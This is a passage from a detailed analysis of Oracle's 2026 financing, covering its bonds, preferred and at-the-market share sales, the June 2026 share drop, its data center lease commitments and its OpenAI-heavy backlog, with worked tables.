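The $50 billion and $40 billion plans together come to $70 billion, because both include the same $20 billion share sale. On June 11, Bowman described the $40 billion as $20 billion of additional money on top of $20 billion already announced.

The new $20 billion is close to the nearly $18 billion that S&P added to its forecast of Oracle's cash shortfall. Oracle has not said how much of the new money will be debt. If all of it is debt, the plan for fiscal year 2027 will be half debt and half equity, like the February program.

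### When could Oracle borrow again?

Oracle wrote in its June release that it "does not expect to issue additional debt in calendar year 2026". This is broader than its February statement, which covered only bonds and did not rule out bank loans.

Maxson may have made a looser commitment on the call. In Moomoo's machine-made transcript, she rules out more debt in 2026 "beyond what is already included in our fiscal year 2027 guidance". That guidance includes the new $20 billion, so under that wording Oracle could borrow some of it before the end of 2026. Dolphin Research's *Oracle (Trans): 2027 capex exceeds 90bn, with one-quarter covered by prepayments* (2026) and ERP Today's *Oracle’s Q4 2026 Earnings Call* do not include the qualifier, but both condense what she said and may have left it out.

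The written release is more reliable because Oracle's staff had time to check the wording. It leaves Oracle free to take on new debt from January to May 2027, which is plenty of time, since the company sold $25 billion of bonds in a few days in February. But the statement is only an expectation, and Oracle could change its plans.

### What the bonds cost

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. Oracle pays a fixed rate of interest on most of its bonds, usually twice a year, and repays the full amount on a set date. It sold bonds twice in fiscal year 2026, and the second sale was more expensive at every length of loan the two had in common:

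| Length of loan | Rate, September 2025 | Rate, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.45% | 4.95% |
| About 7 years | 4.80% | 5.35% |
| 10 years | 5.20% | 5.70% |
| 20 years | 5.875% | 6.55% |
| 30 years | 5.95% | 6.70% |
| 40 years | 6.10% | 6.85% |

Oracle pays about $1.45 billion a year in interest on the February bonds, at an average rate of 5.8%. Fiscal year 2026 included only about four months of that interest, so these bonds alone will add almost $1 billion to Oracle's interest bill in fiscal year 2027.

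Existing shareholders keep all the profit that the borrowed money earns, but Oracle owes the interest whether or not its data centers make money. Bondholders take the risk that Oracle cannot pay. Their loans are unsecured, so they have no claim on particular servers or buildings, though they are paid before shareholders if the company fails. If Oracle becomes riskier, bondholders cannot ask for a higher rate, and the market price of their bonds falls.

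### Preferred shares that convert in 2029

The convertible preferred shares pay a dividend of 6.5%, or $325 million a year. On January 15, 2029, they turn into ordinary shares, so Oracle never has to repay the $5 billion in cash.

The number of ordinary shares depends on their average price over 20 trading days shortly before that date. According to Oracle's annual report, each preferred share, with a face value of $100,000, converts into between 499.8 and 624.8 ordinary shares. Dividing $100,000 by those numbers gives prices of about $200 and $160. Below $160, holders get the maximum number of shares and lose money as the price falls. Between the two prices, they get shares worth what they paid. Above $200, they get the minimum number and gain from any further rise.

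| Average price in January 2029 | Ordinary shares issued | Value to holders |
|---|---|---|
| $129 | 31.2 million | $4.0 billion |
| $160 | 31.2 million | $5.0 billion |
| $184 | 27.2 million | $5.0 billion |
| $200 | 25.0 million | $5.0 billion |
| $250 | 25.0 million | $6.2 billion |

Holders therefore bear the full risk of a fall in the share price and give up the first 25% of any rise. The dividend compensates them for this. It adds up to about $960 million by January 2029, almost exactly enough to cover their loss if the shares ended at $129.

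IFR reported that this sale was among the largest of its kind, behind a $5.75 billion sale by Boeing in 2024. Bankers on the deal told IFR that Oracle could have raised more. The yearly payment of 6.5% is higher than on a ten-year Oracle bond, but it stops after three years, and Oracle can pay it in shares if it is short of cash.

### Selling $20 billion of shares at the market price

In the at-the-market sale described in Oracle's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), five banks act as Oracle's agents and sell its shares in ordinary trades on the exchange. Oracle sets the number of shares they may sell in a day and the lowest price they may accept. It receives the cash one business day after each trade. The banks keep a commission of up to 0.50%, or up to $100 million if Oracle sells the full amount. Oracle can pause the sale at any time and doesn't have to sell any shares.

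The drawback is that Oracle does not know in advance what price it will get, and a lower price means more dilution, the shrinking of existing shareholders' part of the company. With about 2.88 billion shares outstanding before the sale, it works out as follows:

| Average sale price | New shares | Increase in share count | Existing holders' part of the company afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $225.78 (close on the last trading day of May 2026) | 88.6 million | 3.1% | 97.0% |
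| $184 (close on June 11) | 108.7 million | 3.8% | 96.4% |
| $164.58 (Oracle's own example, from January) | 121.5 million | 4.2% | 96.0% |
| $129 | 155.0 million | 5.4% | 94.9% |

Oracle issued about 73 million shares to its employees in fiscal year 2026. A sale at $184 would add about one and a half times as many. The market could absorb them gradually. Roughly 30 million Oracle shares trade on an ordinary day, so the banks would need about three and a half months to sell the new shares if they kept to 5% of the trading.

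Raising $20 billion by selling shares would use much less cash each year than borrowing it. At the current annual dividend of $2.00 a share, Oracle would pay $217 million a year on the new shares if it sold them at $184, or $310 million if it sold them at $129. Interest on $20 billion of debt at February's ten-year rate would be $1.14 billion a year.

The comparison is closer for existing shareholders, who also give up part of the profit. Suppose Oracle would earn $8.00 a share before paying anything for the $20 billion. Selling shares at $184 would reduce that to $7.71, and selling them at $129 would reduce it to $7.59. Borrowing at 5.70% would reduce it to $7.68, after the tax saving on interest. So at June's price the two methods cost shareholders about the same in the first year, and at $129 the bond is cheaper. If profit then grows as fast as Oracle expects, the bond becomes the better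 choice at either price, because the interest stays the same while new shareholders would share in every increase. If the data centers disappoint, selling shares would have been the better choice, because Oracle can cut a dividend but not the interest on a bond.

### Does the plan add up?

A sources-and-uses table sets what a company has to pay against where it will get the money. Customer prepayments both raise Oracle's cash from operations and reduce its net capital spending, so the table must count them only once. There are two correct ways to do that. One starts from net spending and leaves prepayments out of the sources. The other starts from reported spending, here the middle of Oracle's range, and includes them:

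| Fiscal year 2027, billions of dollars | From net spending | From reported spending |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 70.0 | 92.5 |
| Dividends on ordinary shares | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Dividends on preferred shares | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Debt due for repayment | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| **Total uses** | **83.3** | **105.8** |
| New debt and equity | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Customer prepayments and timing effects | already subtracted | 22.5 |
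| **Still needed from operations or savings** | **43.3** | **43.3** |

The debt due includes $3.0 billion of bonds in July 2026 and $2.25 billion in April 2027. Oracle pays less than 3% interest on these bonds, and replacing them at 5.70% would add about $157 million a year in interest. In the table, the $40 billion is assumed to be the total Oracle will raise, without subtracting repayments of old debt, because Oracle described the $43 billion for fiscal year 2026 that way.

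In a simpler version of this sum, Morningstar subtracted the prepayments and the $40 billion from capital spending and concluded that the remaining $30 billion would use up most of Oracle's operating cash flow. Dividends and debt repayments add $13.3 billion to that $30 billion.

Before prepayments, Oracle's operations brought in $27.4 billion in fiscal year 2026. How much it must take from its savings in 2027 depends on how fast that figure grows:

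| Cash from operations before prepayments | Growth | Taken from savings | Savings left in May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27.4 billion | None | $15.9 billion | $16.0 billion |
| $36.7 billion | 34%, the same as forecast revenue | $6.6 billion | $25.3 billion |
| $43.3 billion | 58% | None | $31.9 billion |

The middle case is plausible, since the same figure grew 32% in fiscal year 2026. S&P's forecast is closer to the first. With a shortfall of $42 billion, Oracle would need about $15 billion from savings, on top of the $40 billion of new money, to cover the shortfall, dividends and debt repayments. Oracle can afford either case. But it has less to fall back on than in 2026, when it also received $4.9 billion from selling investments. It had only about $2.3 billion of such long-term investments left, mostly its 15% stake in TikTok's US joint venture.

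Money is tighter from June to December 2026, when Oracle does not expect to borrow. If it spends at an even pace, it will need about $47 billion in those seven months for net capital spending, dividends and maturing bonds. Operations might supply $16 billion to $21 billion. Without the share sale, covering the remaining $26 billion to $31 billion would use up nearly all of Oracle's savings by the end of the year. If it raised the full $20 billion from new shares, it would need only $6 billion to $11 billion from savings. Oracle also has a $10 billion bank credit line, unused as of the end of May, but drawing on it would add debt. To avoid borrowing in 2026, Oracle therefore has little choice but to sell shares, even if the price is lower than it would like.

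## Why did investors sell after a record quarter?

Investors most likely sold because Oracle planned to spend much more in fiscal year 2027 than they expected, without forecasting any more revenue for that year. They would have to supply more money and wait longer to learn whether it paid off. This explanation is hard to prove because Oracle released several pieces of bad news within a few hours.

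Share prices depend mainly on what investors expect a company to earn in the future, so the record quarter mattered less. In September 2025, Oracle (2025) reported that quarterly earnings per share had fallen 2%, but the shares rose 36% the next day because of a forecast that cloud infrastructure revenue would reach $144 billion a year by fiscal year 2030. Axios' *Wall Street loves Oracle's AI story* (2025) called it odd for projections to move such a large company's shares so much.

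### Was it part of a wider fall in AI shares?

AI shares had been falling for days before Oracle's results. The chip designer Broadcom published a disappointing forecast on June 3, and a strong jobs report on June 5 made higher interest rates more likely. The S&P 500 fell 2.64% that day and Oracle fell 9.6%, according to the Miami Herald's *Oracle suffers its roughest session in months ahead of earnings*. By the evening of June 10, Oracle's shares were 19% below their June 1 close.

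But AI shares rose on June 11. The chip-equipment makers Lam Research and KLA each gained more than 12%. Associated Press' *US stocks jump to their best day in 2 months* (2026) reported that AI shares were already climbing before the news about Iran lifted the whole market. The earlier selling may have left Oracle's shareholders nervous, but it cannot explain why Oracle fell while similar shares rose.

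A market-adjusted return estimates how much of a share's movement came from the company's own news. It uses beta, a measure of how far a share has tended to move when the market moves by 1%. Portfolio Terminal (2026), a financial data site, gave Oracle a beta of 1.65 in March. On June 11 the market rose 1.8%, so the calculation is:

- Expected change: 1.65 × 1.8% = 3.0%
- Market-adjusted return: −8.5% − 3.0% = −11.5 percentage points

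Oracle therefore did about 11.5 points worse than its past behavior would suggest, a gap equal to about $67 billion of market value. The exact beta makes little difference. The gap is 11.4 points with the 1.60 in CapEdge's *Oracle Corporation Share Price* and 11.7 with the 1.74 that Google Finance's *Oracle Corp* showed in September.

Most of the gap between Oracle's return and the market's opened overnight, before regular trading on June 11. At 10 a.m. Oracle was down 10.3% and the S&P 500 was up 0.6%, according to Associated Press' *Wall Street recovers some of the week's losses* (2026), which gives Oracle a market-adjusted return of −11.3 points. The gap widened to almost 14 points by 1:45 p.m., after the market jumped and Oracle did not, then narrowed by the close.

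A move of 11.5 points was far larger than usual for a single day. Portfolio Terminal put Oracle's volatility at 49.7% a year, which corresponds to a typical daily move of about 3%. The shares were swinging more widely by June, but the move would still be large. It is less unusual on the day after results, when Oracle's shares have often moved by around 10%.

Beta is an average, and it works poorly on days when AI news drives the market. On June 5 it would have predicted a 4.4% fall for Oracle, less than half the actual fall, although Oracle had published no results. Similarly, Oracle might normally have gained more than 3% on June 11, when AI shares rose strongly, so the estimate of 11.5 points may be too low. The method also measures the combined effect of all Oracle's news and cannot separate the effects of the spending plan, the fundraising and other news.

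### Cash flow, new shares and margins

Oracle's free cash flow was already negative before June. In March the company reported minus $24.7 billion for the previous 12 months, and its shares rose almost 10% that evening (Gerut, 2026, *Oracle blows investors away with 22% 'hyper growth'*). The June figure of minus $23.7 billion was slightly better. Investors could still have sold because they expected larger shortfalls, but in that case the cause was the new spending plan.

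The plan to raise $40 billion from lenders and shareholders probably did more harm. Seo Sang-young of Mirae Asset Securities told Herald Business, a South Korean newspaper, that investors were worried about future cash flow and dilution. Oracle had already announced half of the fundraising, a share sale, in February, but some investors may have hoped that it would never carry out the sale. As recently as March, Magouyrk had said that contracts in which customers pay for the hardware would let Oracle keep expanding "without any negative cash flow".

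Dilution alone is too small to explain the fall. If Oracle sells $20 billion of shares at $184.10, existing shareholders own a smaller part of a company that has $20 billion more in cash:

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $529.5 billion | $549.5 billion |
| Number of shares | 2.876 billion | 2.985 billion |
| Value per share | $184.10 | $184.10 |

Oracle's share sale hurts shareholders only if the company sells the shares for less than they are worth or uses the money badly. Even if Oracle wasted all $20 billion, the loss would be about 3.5% of its market value on June 10. Investors who sold because of the fundraising were therefore probably worried about what the money would earn.

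Oracle's warning that gross margin would fall again could have added to that worry and made investors less sure that the new data centers would be profitable. But the warning did not lower the profit Oracle expected for the year, and its new earnings forecast of $8.05 a share was just above the $8.01 that analysts expected. Gross margin had also fallen throughout fiscal year 2026, including the quarter that investors welcomed in March.

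Some investors also worry that Oracle depends too much on OpenAI. Rebecca Wettemann, an analyst at the research firm Valoir, told SiliconANGLE that Oracle had "too many eggs in the OpenAI basket". Investors knew about this dependence before June 10, so it does not explain why they sold that day.

### More spending, same revenue

Oracle's backlog grew by $85 billion in the quarter to $638 billion, about $42 billion more than analysts expected, but it kept its revenue forecast for fiscal 2027 at $90 billion. Briefing.com, a market-news service, said in *Oracle falls as AI Backlog Soars, But Investors Wanted Better Guidance, Margins* (2026) that this was probably the biggest disappointment in the results. Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site, noted that most other cloud companies had raised their forecasts, and suggested that investors might see Oracle's unchanged forecast as a sign of weaker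 demand.

Weak demand probably did not cause the selling. Oracle said customers were using 97.5% of its AI chips. The company expected to earn only about 12% of its backlog within a year, according to Dolphin Research's *Oracle (Trans)* (2026), so large contracts signed that spring could add little to revenue before June 2027. Oracle's $90 billion forecast was also slightly above analysts' consensus of $88.9 billion.

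The unchanged forecast looks worse next to the spending plan. Oracle's reported capital spending would be $22 billion to $27 billion above the LSEG consensus, and Magouyrk had argued that spending sooner brings revenue sooner. If so, investors might have expected at least some of the extra spending to raise the revenue forecast for 2027. Oracle may have had good reasons not to raise it, since equipment bought in the spring of 2027 would earn little before the fiscal year ended. But investors still faced higher spending in 2027 with no increase in forecast revenue for that year.

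The extra spending in 2027 cannot account for the whole loss either. Even if that spending earned nothing, shareholders would lose at most about $27 billion, well below both the $49 billion drop in market value and the market-adjusted loss of $67 billion. Investors probably also expected Oracle to spend more in later years, or had become less confident in the projects it was already building.

Oracle's shares fell in two steps on the evening of June 10, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. The fundraising plan and the unchanged revenue forecast were in Oracle's written release, while the spending figures and the margin warning came later, on the conference call. Both sets of news seem to have mattered, though some of the later selling may have come from investors who took longer to read the release.

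### Four reactions to Oracle's results

Oracle's three previous results offer a rough test of these explanations:

| Results | Share price reaction | Capital spending forecast | Revenue forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | +36% | Raised to $35 billion for fiscal 2026 | Infrastructure revenue to rise from $18 billion in fiscal 2026 to $144 billion in 2030 |
| December 2025 | −11% | Raised to $50 billion for fiscal 2026 | Unchanged at $67 billion for fiscal 2026 |
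| March 2026 | +9% to +10% (evening trading) | Unchanged at $50 billion for fiscal 2026 | Raised to $90 billion for fiscal 2027 |
| June 2026 | −8.5% | $90 billion to $95 billion for fiscal 2027, far above estimates | Unchanged at $90 billion for fiscal 2027 |

Higher spending did not always push the shares down. In September 2025 Oracle raised its spending budget to $35 billion, according to the financial news site Parameter, on the same day it forecast a huge increase in revenue. The result was the shares' best day since 1992, according to Semafor's *Oracle shares soar on AI contracts* (2025).

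Oracle's backlog grew in all four quarters, but its shares did not always rise. They fell in December and June, even though the backlog beat analysts' estimates both times. Ford and King (2025), in *Oracle slides by most since January on mounting AI spending*, reported that the December backlog was about $4 billion above estimates. They also quoted JPMorgan analyst Mark Murphy, who wrote that investors kept expecting extra capital spending to produce revenue faster than it did.

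In March, Oracle raised its revenue forecast for fiscal year 2027 from $89 billion to $90 billion without increasing the capital spending it planned to reach it. Oninvest, an investment news site, reported that the analysts' consensus was $86.7 billion, $3.3 billion below the new forecast. The consensus was also below the earlier forecast, so many analysts had not believed that one.

In all four cases, the shares rose when revenue forecasts improved enough to justify the spending and fell when spending grew much faster than expected revenue. December is a less clear example than the table suggests, because Oracle probably raised its revenue forecast for fiscal year 2027 to $89 billion that month. The forecast was $85 billion in October, and the December results were the only ones between then and March. The shares fell anyway, perhaps because $4 billion of extra revenue looked small beside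 $15 billion of extra spending.

Four cases are too few to prove a rule. If each reaction were a coin toss, any given rule would match all four one time in 16. Someone who tried six unrelated rules would have about a 32% chance of finding at least one that fit. Other explanations could also fit the cases. For example, cloud revenue fell just short of estimates in December and June, while infrastructure revenue met them in March.

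Oracle's shares fell 1.7% after its next results, in September 2026, less than their typical daily move, according to FN2's *Oracle Corporation earnings overview*. Oracle is due to report again on December 14, 2026.

### What analysts concluded

Most analysts still recommended the shares. MarketBeat (2026) counted 29 "buy" ratings and three "strong buy" ratings on June 11. Jain (2026) reported in *ORCL Stock Tumbles 10% Despite Earnings Beat* that Guggenheim saw "no apparently good reason" for the selling and kept its price target at $400, more than twice the closing price. Guggenheim argued that Oracle was becoming less dependent on a few customers, because four customers had each signed contracts worth at least $8 billion.

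Other supporters had more reservations. Bernstein raised its target from $319 to $325 but said the spending and fundraising plans were unlikely to win over skeptics soon. Citi kept a buy rating and a $330 target but called the results mixed because of pressure on gross margin. Bank of America kept its buy rating and $240 target and dismissed the fall as "noise". Yet it expected free cash flow to stay negative through fiscal year 2029, according to Miami Herald's *Bank of America revisits Oracle stock price target after post-earnings selloff*. Investors who accepted that forecast could still have sold because they didn't want to wait three more years for positive cash flow.

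These ratings are weak evidence that the market was wrong. Analysts at banks and brokers recommend buying far more often than selling, and their price targets are usually forecasts for about a year ahead. The investment bank Stephens was less optimistic, with a neutral rating and a target about 9% below the share price, according to another MarketBeat (2026) notice.

Morningstar came closest to estimating how much the spending plan reduced Oracle's value. It cut its fair value estimate from $220 to $207 a share, mainly because higher capital spending would reduce free cash flow. The cut was 5.9%, or about $37 billion for the whole company, while the share price fell 8.5%. Morningstar therefore thought much of the fall was justified but somewhat too large, and called the shares, which closed 11% below its new estimate, "moderately undervalued". Its formal rating was still "fairly valued" because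 it considered the estimate very uncertain.

Analysts at Citizens JMP said that faster construction was hurting gross margins in the short term and raising doubts about spending, funding and returns, Reuters reported. Melius Research questioned whether Oracle could keep to its spending plan. If OpenAI or Anthropic, another large AI developer, offered more business, Oracle might have to spend more to win it or risk losing customers to competitors. Investors had some reason to share that doubt, since Oracle's capital spending in fiscal year 2026 was $20.7 billion higher than the company had forecast in September 2025.

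## What does Oracle owe on data centers it does not own?

By the end of May 2026, Oracle had signed about $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun, almost all for data centers. This was about twice what it owed on its bonds and loans, and none of it was on Oracle's balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes. The leases run for 15 to 19 years, much longer than Oracle's contracts with the customers who are supposed to pay for them.

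### How developers pay for the buildings

Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, goes by the name Project Jupiter. Its financing follows a common pattern:

1. A developer finds a site, and Oracle signs a long lease before the building exists.
2. The developer sets up a company for the project. Banks lend it most of the construction money, and investors put in the rest. For Jupiter, banks lent about $18 billion in late 2025 and the investment firm Blue Owl put in several billion dollars, according to 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*, a Chinese news report.
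3. The banks try to sell parts of the loan to other investors, which gives them room to lend again.
4. When the building is ready, Oracle starts paying rent and installs servers and chips.
5. A customer such as OpenAI pays Oracle for computing. Oracle pays the rent out of that money, and the developer repays its lenders out of the rent.

The developer's company has little besides Oracle's rent to repay its loans with, so its lenders depend on that rent. Oracle does not normally owe the developer's debt. Its annual report mentions one exception, a lease for which Oracle guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of the landlord's borrowing, due in September 2026.

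Leasing reduces the cash Oracle needs up front. Jupiter's $18 billion loan alone equals about a quarter of the $70 billion that Oracle planned to fund itself in fiscal year 2027, although a developer spends such a loan over several years. Oracle would have to raise that money now if it built the campus itself, but leasing lets it pay later, when the site should already be earning revenue.

In *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, a Reuters analysis from August 2026, Moody's analyst David Gonzales agreed that leases reduce the initial investment but said they also limit Oracle's financial flexibility. He told Ranganathan that Oracle cannot sell a building it does not own or pledge it to a lender. This matters little while Oracle can borrow without collateral, as it does with its bonds, but it would matter much more if lenders became reluctant. An owner could then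 sell a campus and rent it back, but Oracle could offer only the chips inside, which lose value faster than the building.

Leasing may also cost more in the end, because the rent has to cover the developer's interest and profit.

### The commitments in the annual report

Oracle's annual report of June 22, 2026 gives these obligations as of May 31:

| Obligation | Billions of dollars | On the balance sheet? |
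|---|---|---|
| Bonds, loans and other borrowing | 129.5 | Yes |
| Leases that have begun | 37.9 | Yes |
| Leases signed but not begun | 260 | No |
| Purchase commitments, mainly for data center power | 13.3 | No |

Oracle expected the $260 billion of leases to begin between the summer of 2026 and fiscal year 2029, which ends in May 2029. Such figures are usually plain sums of future payments. If this one is, and the average lease runs for 17 years, the rent will be about $15.3 billion a year once every lease has begun. Oracle paid $3.0 billion on its leases in fiscal year 2026, when its operations brought in $32.0 billion of cash. Most rent counts as a running cost rather than capital spending, so the new leases will reduce cash from operations unless revenue from the sites covers the rent.

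Most of the commitments date from the autumn of 2025:

| Date | Leases signed but not begun |
|---|---|
| August 31, 2025 | $100 billion |
| November 30, 2025 | $248 billion |
| May 31, 2026 | $260 billion |
| August 31, 2026 | $288 billion |

The first two figures come from *Oracle Lease Commits*, a note by the credit research firm CreditSights, and the last comes from EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). The total leaves out leases that have already begun, so it understates how much Oracle has signed. Over fiscal year 2026, the liability for leases that had begun rose from $16.4 billion to $37.9 billion.

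Oracle disclosed $248 billion of the leases in December 2025, although Ranganathan wrote that the extent of its spending, including the leases, came to light in June 2026. Bryant (2025), in *Oracle’s $248 Billion Rent is Next AI ‘Bombshell'*, pointed out that the number was missing from the earnings release and appeared a day later in a longer filing. Oracle made that filing on December 11, the day its shares fell 11%. The June figure was only $12 billion higher, and Oracle published it eleven days after the June 11 fall, so it cannot have caused that fall.

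The commitments then grew by $28 billion over the summer. On the September 10 conference call, Magouyrk said that more than $30 billion of new AI contracts would need no additional money from Oracle, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of the call. The customers prepay for the hardware or bring their own. Oracle has not said whether any of the new leases are for those customers. If they are, Oracle still owes the rent, even though it did not have to pay for the chips.

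### When a lease goes on the balance sheet

Under US accounting rules, a lease goes on the tenant's balance sheet when the landlord makes the building available. Until then, it appears only in the notes to the accounts. Oracle can therefore sign a binding 15-year lease and show no liability for it while the data center is being built.

On the day the lease begins, the tenant records the rent as a liability, along with an asset of similar size for the right to use the building. The liability is smaller than the total rent because a dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. Oracle applies an average interest rate of 5.7% to its leases for this calculation. At that rate, if a tenant owed $1 billion at the end of each year for 15 years, the rent would total $15 billion but the liability would be about $9.9 billion.

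If the $260 billion is spread evenly over 17 years, it would add liabilities of about $164 billion as the leases began, roughly estimated by the same method. That alone is more than Oracle's bonds and loans. The leases would still not appear in the "notes payable and other borrowings" that most news reports quote as Oracle's debt, because the accounts list lease liabilities separately.

Many credit analysts include leases that have not yet begun in what Oracle owes. Oracle will pay interest on a 30-year bond bought today from the same cash it has promised to its landlords, so a lease's start date makes little difference to the bondholder. Oracle has already signed the leases and would find it hard to get out of them.

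However, data centers still under construction earn Oracle nothing yet, so adding all the rent it will owe on them to this year's debt makes its leverage look higher than it will be if they open as planned. Oracle may also owe less if a developer delivers late or not at all. A fairer estimate would count each site's future revenue as well as its rent, but the revenue is much less certain.

### What if the customer leaves first?

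Andrew Chang, an analyst at S&P, called the difference in length between Oracle's leases and its customer contracts an "absolutely key risk", Ranganathan reported. Customers sign for up to five years. Suppose Oracle rents a site for $1 billion a year, and its customer signs for five years from the day the lease begins and then leaves:

| Length of lease | Total rent | Rent during the customer's contract | Rent still to pay | Share still to pay |
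|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | $15 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | 67% |
| 17 years | $17 billion | $5 billion | $12 billion | 71% |
| 19 years | $19 billion | $5 billion | $14 billion | 74% |

If all $260 billion of leases ran for 17 years and every customer had a five-year contract, about $184 billion of the rent would fall due after those contracts ended. Oracle would not lose all of that, since some customers would stay and new ones would replace those who left. But it would have to pay that rent with revenue from contracts it has not yet signed.

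How much it lost would depend on the price it could get from the next customer. Suppose that the first customer pays $5 billion a year for computing at the site. Rent takes $1 billion, and chips, power and staff take another $2.25 billion. That leaves a profit margin of 35%, the middle of the range Magouyrk gave in June, though the share that goes on rent is an assumption. After five years Oracle finds a new customer, replaces the chips as they wear out and has the same costs as before. Over the last ten years of a 15-year lease, the results would be:

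| Price the new customer pays | Revenue per year | Profit or loss per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% higher | $6.0 billion | +$2.75 billion | +$27.5 billion |
| The same | $5.0 billion | +$1.75 billion | +$17.5 billion |
| 20% lower | $4.0 billion | +$0.75 billion | +$7.5 billion |
| 35% lower | $3.25 billion | None | None |
| 50% lower | $2.5 billion | −$0.75 billion | −$7.5 billion |
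| No customer, site empty | None | −$1.0 billion | −$10.0 billion |

Oracle would accept even half the old price, because it would lose more by leaving the site empty. With a five-year lease, it could have left. But a long lease guarantees Oracle the site if demand grows, and Oracle then keeps the extra profit.

So far, prices have moved in Oracle's favor. Magouyrk said in September that Oracle had renewed the contract or found a new customer for every AI chip whose contract expired between June and August, at prices 20% above the original contract. Most of the chips were reportedly at least four years old, which is good evidence that old chips do not quickly become worthless.

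It is weaker evidence about the new leases. Chips that old date from 2022 or earlier, when Oracle's AI business was tiny, and they came up for renewal during a shortage. At a site that opens in 2027, a five-year contract would end in 2032, when contracts for a lot of other capacity at Oracle and its competitors would also end. Chang argued that Oracle can meet its lease payments only if AI demand is still at least as strong years from now.

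### Project Jupiter's $18 billion loan

The banks that financed Project Jupiter have had trouble selling the loan. On September 18, 2026, Santander, Jefferies and other banks were privately quoting 89 to 91 cents per dollar of the loan, 钛媒体 reported. At those prices, the $18 billion loan was worth $16.0 billion to $16.4 billion. Healthy loans usually trade close to full value.

The reports differ on the cause. 高, in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*, points to growing concern about Oracle's borrowing and its weaker credit, two months after S&P lowered its rating. 钛媒体 blames local opposition to the campus in its headline. Both could have put buyers off. If Oracle's credit was the main reason, loans for its other sites should have lost value too, whereas local opposition would affect only the Jupiter loan.

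A lower price for the loan makes the next project more expensive to finance, though it does not change Oracle's rent, and the bank that sells the loan takes the loss. Someone who buys a similar loan with four years left at 90 cents on the dollar earns about three percentage points more a year than the loan's own interest rate, and would have little reason to make a new loan to a similar project for much less. The banks also have less room for new loans because they have had to keep more Oracle-related debt than they planned, according to a Financial Times report cited by 高.

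Later that month, Oracle sent the developer, a Blue Owl subsidiary, a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from obligations it cannot meet because of events outside its control. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, Oracle wants to delay its payments if the campus misses its 2028 opening date, and is not trying to leave the project. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* says the payments are rent. Oracle said the project was on schedule, and Blue Owl said the notice did not change the financial commitments.

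The notice still matters to the lenders, because they are repaid from the rent. If the developer had borrowed the full $18 billion at, say, 6.5%, it would owe almost $100 million in interest each month. Without rent, it would have to pay that from its reserves or ask its investors for more money.

In late October, Doña Ana County's commissioners also agreed to notify the developers of a potential breach of their bond agreement, Searchlight New Mexico reported in *Commissioners to notify Project Jupiter developers of potential breach of bond agreement* (2026).

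In November, a small piece of the Jupiter loan, $25 million, went up for auction. Ehsan (2026), in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*, described it as part of a sale of a dozen data center loans worth about $500 million. Bloomberg identified the seller as the Dutch bank ING, which did not confirm it. Buyers had until November 19 to submit sealed bids, and no price was known when the sale began. The 89 to 91 cents from September was only what banks were quoting, so an auction would be a better test of what investors would pay. Ehsan noted that a bank may sell because it wants to lend less to one industry or needs to free up capital, so the sale does not mean that the loans are in trouble.

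### The Michigan campus and Blue Owl's withdrawal

A company called RD Michigan Property Owner issued $14 billion of debt for the campus in Saline, Michigan. Ranganathan reported that this funding is explicitly tied to Oracle's credit rating, even though Oracle is not the borrower. Oracle has warned that a downgrade could affect the terms of its data center leases, so it might pay part of any extra borrowing cost through its rent. A rise of a quarter of a percentage point in the interest rate on the $14 billion, for example, would add $35 million a year.

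In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl had backed out of funding a $10 billion data center that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI. The project was probably the Saline campus, for which Oracle had signed a contract two months earlier. The newspaper attributed the decision to concerns about Oracle's rising debt and spending commitments, but Blue Owl told Reuters that Oracle's debt had nothing to do with it.

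Blue Owl's denial has some support, because at about the same time it invested billions of dollars in Jupiter, a campus with the same tenant. But that investment also gave it a reason not to criticize Oracle in public. And a firm that already depends on Oracle's rent at one large site could reasonably turn down a second, even if it expects Oracle to pay.

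## Can Oracle's customers pay, and will the data centers earn a return?

OpenAI, which accounts for about half of Oracle's backlog, has enough cash to pay its bills in 2027. After that it will need far more revenue or far more money from investors. If the customers do pay, Oracle should earn more on its data centers than the capital costs it. The margin is thin if revenue lasts only five years, and Oracle's claim of a return "in the high 20s" makes the margin look larger than it is.

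### When the backlog becomes revenue

In its annual report, Oracle split the $638 billion by when it expects to deliver the service:

| Period | Share of backlog | Revenue | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to May 2027 | 12% | $77 billion | $77 billion |
| June 2027 to May 2029 | 34% | $217 billion | $108 billion |
| June 2029 to May 2031 | 34% | $217 billion | $108 billion |
| After May 2031 | 20% | $128 billion | – |

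More than half of the backlog, about $345 billion, is more than three years away. The first year's revenue is fairly safe, since signed contracts cover about 85% of the $90 billion Oracle forecast for fiscal year 2027, and customers usually renew their software support.

The later years depend more on contracts that Oracle has not yet signed. Its long-term target of 31% growth a year implies revenue of about $220 billion in fiscal year 2030, and the backlog supplies roughly half of that.

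Maxson told analysts in June that the shares of Oracle's booked business due in the first three years would rise over the coming quarters, and that has begun to happen. *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business* (Mark, 2026) puts the share due within a year at 13%, or about $86 billion.

The value of Oracle's backlog depends on whether its customers can pay. Oracle warns in its annual report that some of them "may be highly leveraged" and that credit checks and prepayments cannot remove the risk that they won't pay.

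### The $300 billion contract

Oracle's backlog was only about $138 billion in May 2025. That July, OpenAI and Oracle announced plans to develop 4.5 gigawatts of data centers together. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power over roughly five years, starting in 2027. The full terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI would owe if it cancelled or wanted less.

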